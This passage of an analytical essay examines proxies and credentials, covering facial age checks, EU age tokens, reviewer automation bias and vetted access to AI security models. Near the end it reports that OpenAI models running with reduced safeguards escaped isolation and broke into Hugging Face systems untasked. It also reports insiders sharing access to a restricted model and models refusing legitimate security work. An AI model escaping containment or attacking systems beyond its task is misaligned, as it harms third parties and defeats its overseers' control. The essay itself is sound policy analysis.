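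Bolinger argues that the man in the alley could easily have foreseen and avoided looking like an attacker, while the visitor could do nothing about what the source had said. A fair rule about mistakes has to rely on signs that defenders can recognise and other people can predict and avoid. In another of her cases, a Black man hurries out of the rain into a lobby with a cash machine and reaches for his wallet, and a frightened woman tasers him. By this test his race can't count as a sign of aggression, whatever the local crime figures, and never hurrying indoors would be a lot to ask of him.

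The same philosopher, now publishing as Jorgensen, applies similar conditions to prediction in criminal justice. People must be able to find out which features count and to control them. Any burden they can't avoid must be fairly shared, or outweighed by benefits to the same people. She concludes that these conditions rule out the most common uses of prediction in setting bail and policing street crime, because those uses rely on features that people didn't choose or that reflect existing injustice. The conditions might allow prediction of white-collar crime.

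A man can't avoid being of military age, so a targeting rule that relied on it would fail these conditions. Speakers of African American English could get fewer of their posts flagged by writing differently, but they would have to give up their own dialect to suit a badly trained classifier. Nobody can choose to have an older face, but the burden of facial age checks is shared more widely because everyone goes through being 17. That burden lasts much longer for a 25-year-old who looks 17, and longer still if she has no passport. She gets little of the benefit, which goes mainly to children. Whether the check treats her fairly depends largely on how easily she can prove her age another way, and on whether she or the platform pays for it.

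## Ways to harden a proxy or do without it

A 25-year-old who looks 17 would benefit from an age check that didn't depend on her face, provided a 15-year-old couldn't easily get past it. We can compare the options using the earlier condition for a trustworthy sign, which is that the gain from passing, *b*, must be greater than the burden of passing for honest people, *c*₁, but less than the burden for fakers, *c*₀. A remedy helps if it raises *c*₀ above *b* while keeping *c*₁ below *b*, or if it lowers *b*.

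| Response | Effect on faking | Honest people who pay most |
|---|---|---|
| Features that are harder to fake | Raises the cost | Those without the right device |
| Several features together | Raises the cost if each needs a separate act | Those who lack one of the features |
| Secrecy and frequent change | Raises the cost of learning the rule | Those near the limit who guess wrong |
| Penalties | Adds a risk | Those whom someone wrongly accuses |
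| Human review | Raises the cost if reviewers look for themselves | Those who have to wait |
| Credentials | Makes forgery very hard, but not borrowing | Those without papers |
| Relying on the proxy less | Lowers the gain | Those who wanted what the operator restricts |

### Harder features, and more of them

The hardest features to fake are those that people can't change without giving up what they want. A radar crew can hide from a Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals, by switching off the radar, but then the crew can't use it. Few statuses have such a feature. For example, a child can make herself look older on camera without giving up anything she wants.

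Operators can also make the sensor harder to fool. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) rates facial age estimation as very vulnerable to injection attacks, in which someone feeds the software false images in place of the camera's. Operators can prevent these attacks by accepting only trusted devices, but then nobody can take the check in a web browser, and fewer honest people can take it at all.

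Combining checks involves a similar trade-off. Suppose each of two checks wrongly passes 10% of children and wrongly rejects 5% of adults. If the errors are independent, a site that requires both checks admits 1% of children but rejects almost 10% of adults. A site that accepts either check rejects only 0.25% of adults but admits 19% of children.

The chances aren't independent if one act defeats both checks, as with the false medical convoy. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers bank, mobile phone and credit card checks easy for a child to pass with access to an adult's account, phone or card. A parent's unlocked phone might give a child all three. A site that required all of these checks would be hardly safer than one that required only one, but it would turn away every adult without a credit card. Adding a face estimate to the bank check would do more, because borrowing a parent's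 phone doesn't change how old a child looks.

### Secrecy and frequent change

If an operator keeps its rule secret, fakers have to spend effort finding it out. But honest people near the limit also have to guess, so secrecy can increase classification errors (a positive "price of opacity").

Frequent rule changes shorten the time any method of faking works. Suppose a way past a filter takes 30 units of effort to find and is then worth one unit a day. The search is worthwhile if the operator changes the filter every 90 days, but not if it does so every 20. Frequent changes work best against people who act alone, because someone who sells the method to 1,000 customers needs to recover only 0.03 units from each.

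Both policies make the operator less accountable. People can't avoid a feature they don't know about, or show that somebody misapplied a rule they have never seen. Operators could publish what a rule is meant to detect, explain each decision and let independent auditors inspect the details in confidence. An auditor could check whether a classifier flags a dialect too often, though the people it flags would have to trust the auditor.

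Keeping a key secret burdens honest people much less than keeping a rule secret. Anyone can read the code of the European Union's age verification app, but a forger would also need the secret key that an approved body uses to sign its statements, and adults lose nothing by not knowing that key.

### Penalties

As with the random audits described earlier, the less likely faking is to be caught, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose an account is worth 10 to a child, or 9 after subtracting the trouble of lying about her age, and platforms catch one liar in 20. To deter her, the penalty would have to exceed 180, or 18 times the account's full value. Few people would want to punish a 14-year-old so severely for typing a false birthday. Closing the account only takes back what she gained, and she may be able to open another.

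Penalties suit armies better because an army that fakes medical signals has commanders whom a court can try, may lose its allies' support, and needs the enemy to respect the same signals when its own soldiers are wounded. The ban on perfidy depends on incentives like these.

Legislators can fine the platform instead of the child. This gives the platform a reason to check, but it doesn't make the check harder to cheat. If the platform is fined only for the children it misses, it also has a reason to reject more honest users.

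### Human review

A human reviewer can help by finding evidence that the model didn't have. Someone handling an appeal can ask for a birth certificate, but a reviewer who sees only the same selfie faces the same limit as the model.

Reviewers also tend to accept what a machine suggests. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 46%. The officers who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names had much less chance of noticing a mistake than radiologists trained to read scans.

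If a machine is right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers will agree with it 95% of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. It is more useful to measure how often they accept a wrong answer, which an operator can do by mixing in cases that the machine is known to get wrong. If reviewers look properly at one case in five and spot 80% of the errors in those cases, they correct only 16% of all the machine's errors.

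Having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer should reduce this problem, but it takes more of their time. Ofcom counted 69 million age checks in six months. Spending five minutes reviewing each one would take 5.75 million hours, the work of more than 6,000 people. Reviewing one in a hundred would take about 64 people, so review is more practical for appeals and doubtful cases.

### How an age token works

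A credential is a statement about a person's status from someone who has checked the fact that constitutes it. An age token is a digital credential that shows only whether its holder has reached a certain age. It works roughly as follows:

1. The user proves her age once to an issuer, for example with a passport.
2. The issuer writes a statement of her age or date of birth, signs it with a secret key and sends it to her phone. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if somebody has altered the statement.
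3. When she opens an account, the platform asks her phone for proof that she is over 16. The request includes a random number, so nobody can answer it by replaying an old reply.
4. Her phone sends the proof, and the platform checks it against the public keys of the issuers it trusts.
5. The platform learns that she is over 16, but not her name or birthday.

The European Commission has built an app on this pattern. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reports that each member state approves the issuers, such as banks, post offices and digital identity providers. The proofs stay on the user's phone, and no central EU database records people's ages. Issuers don't learn where people use their proofs. Each proof works only once, so platforms can't use it to track someone across sites.

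A plain signed token would leave a gap in this privacy. If the phone showed every platform the issuer's signature, the issuer and a platform could compare records and identify the user. The EU app uses zero-knowledge proofs, according to The Next Web's *The EU says its age verification app is ready* (2026). These show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In general terms, the phone proves that it holds a date of birth *d* and a signature *s* such that

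*s* is a trusted issuer's valid signature on *d*, and *d* ≤ today − 16 years,

but it sends neither *d* nor *s*.

The app can prove this without showing the signature. A common illustration of this kind of proof uses a colour-blind man who holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them to a friend, who says whether he swapped them. A friend who saw no difference would guess right half the time, and would have less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The man becomes convinced that the colours differ, but never learns which ball is red. The app uses mathematics, and a cheat's chance of success is similarly tiny.

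### The EU app in 2026

The app has been ready for member states to adapt since 15 April 2026. The European Commission's *The EU approach to age verification* explains that it starts with proof of being over 18, for uses such as pornography and gambling sites, and that developers can easily adapt it to other ages. Proving "over 16" would take the same steps with a different threshold. The Commission also plans to publish a list of trusted issuers, which platforms would need to determine whose signatures to accept.

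Seven countries are piloting the app, and the Commission expects it to be available throughout the EU by the end of 2026. Countries can offer it separately or as part of the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app for official documents, as the European Commission (2026) recommended in April. PPC Land, a marketing news site, objects that the plan depends on 27 national administrations and reaches only people who download, set up and use the app.

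The app may soon matter much more, because in September the Commission proposed the Kids Act, which would ban children under 13 from social media and require parental supervision until 15. *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026) reports that the act would also extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services. Member states and the European Parliament still have to approve it. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Estonia rejects age limits, several countries dislike the restricted accounts for 13- and 14-year-olds, and countries including Germany have doubts about making parents prove custody.

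Custody is harder to certify than age because a court can transfer it from one parent to another, so a credential that was accurate when issued could later be wrong. An issuer would have to keep checking who has custody or make its credentials expire quickly.

### Borrowed proofs and missing papers

For an adult with a passport and a phone, *c*₁ is low, because setting up the token takes a few minutes. A child has practically no way to forge one, but she doesn't need to. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that an adult may be able to register their own identity document on a child's phone, or lend the child a phone for a single check. The child would then present genuine proof about the adult.

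An app can ask for the owner's fingerprint or face before it releases a proof. That stops a child who has only picked up the phone, but not one whose father is willing to help. Platforms could ask for a new proof every month, which would make helping a child more trouble, but every honest adult would also have to produce 12 proofs a year.

Privacy also makes penalties harder to apply, because nobody can find out who lent a proof that can't be linked to a person. A traceable proof would expose lenders, but it would also let somebody list the adult sites each person visits. An issuer could limit how many proofs a phone receives, which would hinder someone who sold hundreds of them but not a parent who gave away one.

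People who are old enough to use a platform can't easily prove it if they have no documents. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Age Verification for Online Platforms* (2026), a Canadian study, points out that some adults and most children have no government photo ID. A 16-year-old is also unlikely to have a credit card, a phone contract or a driving licence. If the age limit is 16, people who have just turned 16 therefore have the greatest need for proof of age and are the least likely to have it. This is less of a problem in countries that issue an identity card to every teenager.

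Many people who have documents would rather not show them. According to Yoti, 81% of Instagram users who had to prove their age chose a face estimate over uploading a document. Yoti sells face estimates, and some of those users may have been children who hoped to pass as older, but the figure suggests that honest people are reluctant to hand over a passport. A token that keeps the passport away from the platform could reduce that reluctance if people believe the platform never sees the passport.

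### Vetted access to AI models

AI companies use credentials too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered fewer refusals to people it had vetted, when many security specialists were finding that models refused their legitimate work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request for code that demonstrates a known security flaw. The standard model refused, but an approved user who sent the same words got a working demonstration, because OpenAI had added a record of who was asking.

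The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels above standard access.

| Access | Who can get it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Nothing |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Some general models refuse less defensive work, such as analysing malicious software |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after stronger checks | More models refuse less, and specialised models help with work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems |

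Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for a subscription, verify their identity and use a physical security key to sign in. OpenAI may ask applicants about their security experience and planned work. It also considers how much they could strengthen security more widely. Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not share their access, and OpenAI monitors how they use it.

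Biologists have a similar route through GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that OpenAI offers to organisations that pass its vetting. In May 2026, OpenAI extended access to vetted developers and US government partners who work on defences against biological threats (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Since September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

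Most of the published results concern how much the models will do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the separate filters. The model's own training therefore caused nearly all the refusals of these requests, and a vetted specialist who needed this kind of help would have gained almost nothing from Blue.

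OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and Google issued a fix. They found over 400 more in the core of a widely used operating system. This is strong evidence that defenders can benefit from such a model, but we can learn little from it about the vetting, because none of these figures measures how many approved users misused their access or how many honest applicants OpenAI turned away.

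Some honest people do seem to lose access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes losing access after more than a month because of a technical fault. OpenAI asked the user to verify again, and the new check found them ineligible. Another user reported the same problem. Two complaints can't establish an error rate, but they show that a credential can fail even when the facts about its holder haven't changed.

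### Who someone is and what they intend

In April 2026 a small group got into Claude Mythos Preview, a security model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used that member's access, along with leaked information, to guess where the model was. They got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group reportedly didn't use the model for attacks, and Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Physical security keys make it much harder for a stranger to steal an account, but they don't stop an insider from sharing access.

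A more basic difficulty arises when the account's rightful user intends harm. A nurse who plans to poison his uncle can prove he is a nurse as easily as any other nurse can, so *c*₀ equals *c*₁ for intention, and the credential doesn't distinguish him from nurses who mean no harm.

Vetting can still make malicious users rarer. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the provider approves 80% of honest applicants but only 5% of malicious ones, perhaps because most of those have no relevant job. About one approved user in 16,000 would then be malicious. That rate might justify answering questions about software flaws, but not a question for which one misuse would be a billion times as bad as a refusal. The provider would also turn away a fifth of the honest applicants.

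The provider also knows whom to report if something goes wrong, so a vetted specialist is much easier to penalize than an anonymous user. But penalties come too late if the first misuse is a catastrophe.

Legitimate use is easier to verify in security work than in biology. A legitimate test differs from a break-in largely because the owner has given permission, and permission can leave a record. No comparable record shows what a virologist will do with an answer. OpenAI expects to widen access as it becomes more confident about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. A provider could ask users to prove that they control a system before a model attacks it, or to produce the client's written consent.

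Even a user with good intentions may not control what an AI agent does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's own models, running with reduced safeguards in a security test, escaped their isolation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it. Vetting the user would not have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's newest restricted security model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

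### Relying on the proxy less

The remaining options reduce how much depends on the classification. Safe completions do this for AI models by limiting the answer whoever is asking.

An army can limit where, when and against what kinds of object it uses a weapon, as the ICRC proposes. Suppose a weapon wrongly strikes 1% of the civilian vehicles it encounters. On average, it would strike five a day on a road that 500 use daily, but only one every 50 days on a desert track that two use daily. The classifier is equally accurate in both places, but far fewer civilians are exposed to its mistakes on the track. A time limit also helps, because less can change before a strike.

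These limits make a weapon less useful, and an enemy can exploit them. If a weapon never operates in towns, enemy units have a reason to move into them, which endangers more civilians. If it strikes only vehicles, soldiers can avoid it by walking. The army also has to keep to its own limits when it is losing. A timer that switches the weapon off is harder to ignore than an order, though somebody still has to set it. Commanders also still have to judge status, but at an earlier stage, and they may wrongly believe that an area is empty.

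Online services can make less depend on a user's age. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that minors may have less reason to get around safer default settings than to get around a block. Suppose a child would gain 10 points of benefit from having an adult account instead of a child's account, and borrowing her mother's phone to pass the age check is 3 points of trouble. She will borrow it. If the platform improves the child's account until the gain is only 2 points, she won't, even though the check is no harder to pass.

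A platform could go further and remove risky features for everyone, such as feeds that never end. That would protect both a 15-year-old who gets past an age limit of 16 and a 17-year-old who is old enough to pass it. A study by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy notes that age limits don't directly address the advertising business that rewards platforms for keeping people online. But removing these features would reduce platforms' revenue, and adults would lose features many of them like. It is also unclear which features to remove. The same study reports that the overall link between time on social media and teenagers' mental health is small and mixed, but that the evidence of harm from compulsive use is more consistent.

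Some services, such as pornography sites, can't be made safe for all ages, so their operators have to identify adults somehow. A social network could make the safe version its default and check the ages only of users who ask for more. Fewer people would have to prove their age, but a 25-year-old who looks 17 and has no passport might still be unable to prove theirs.
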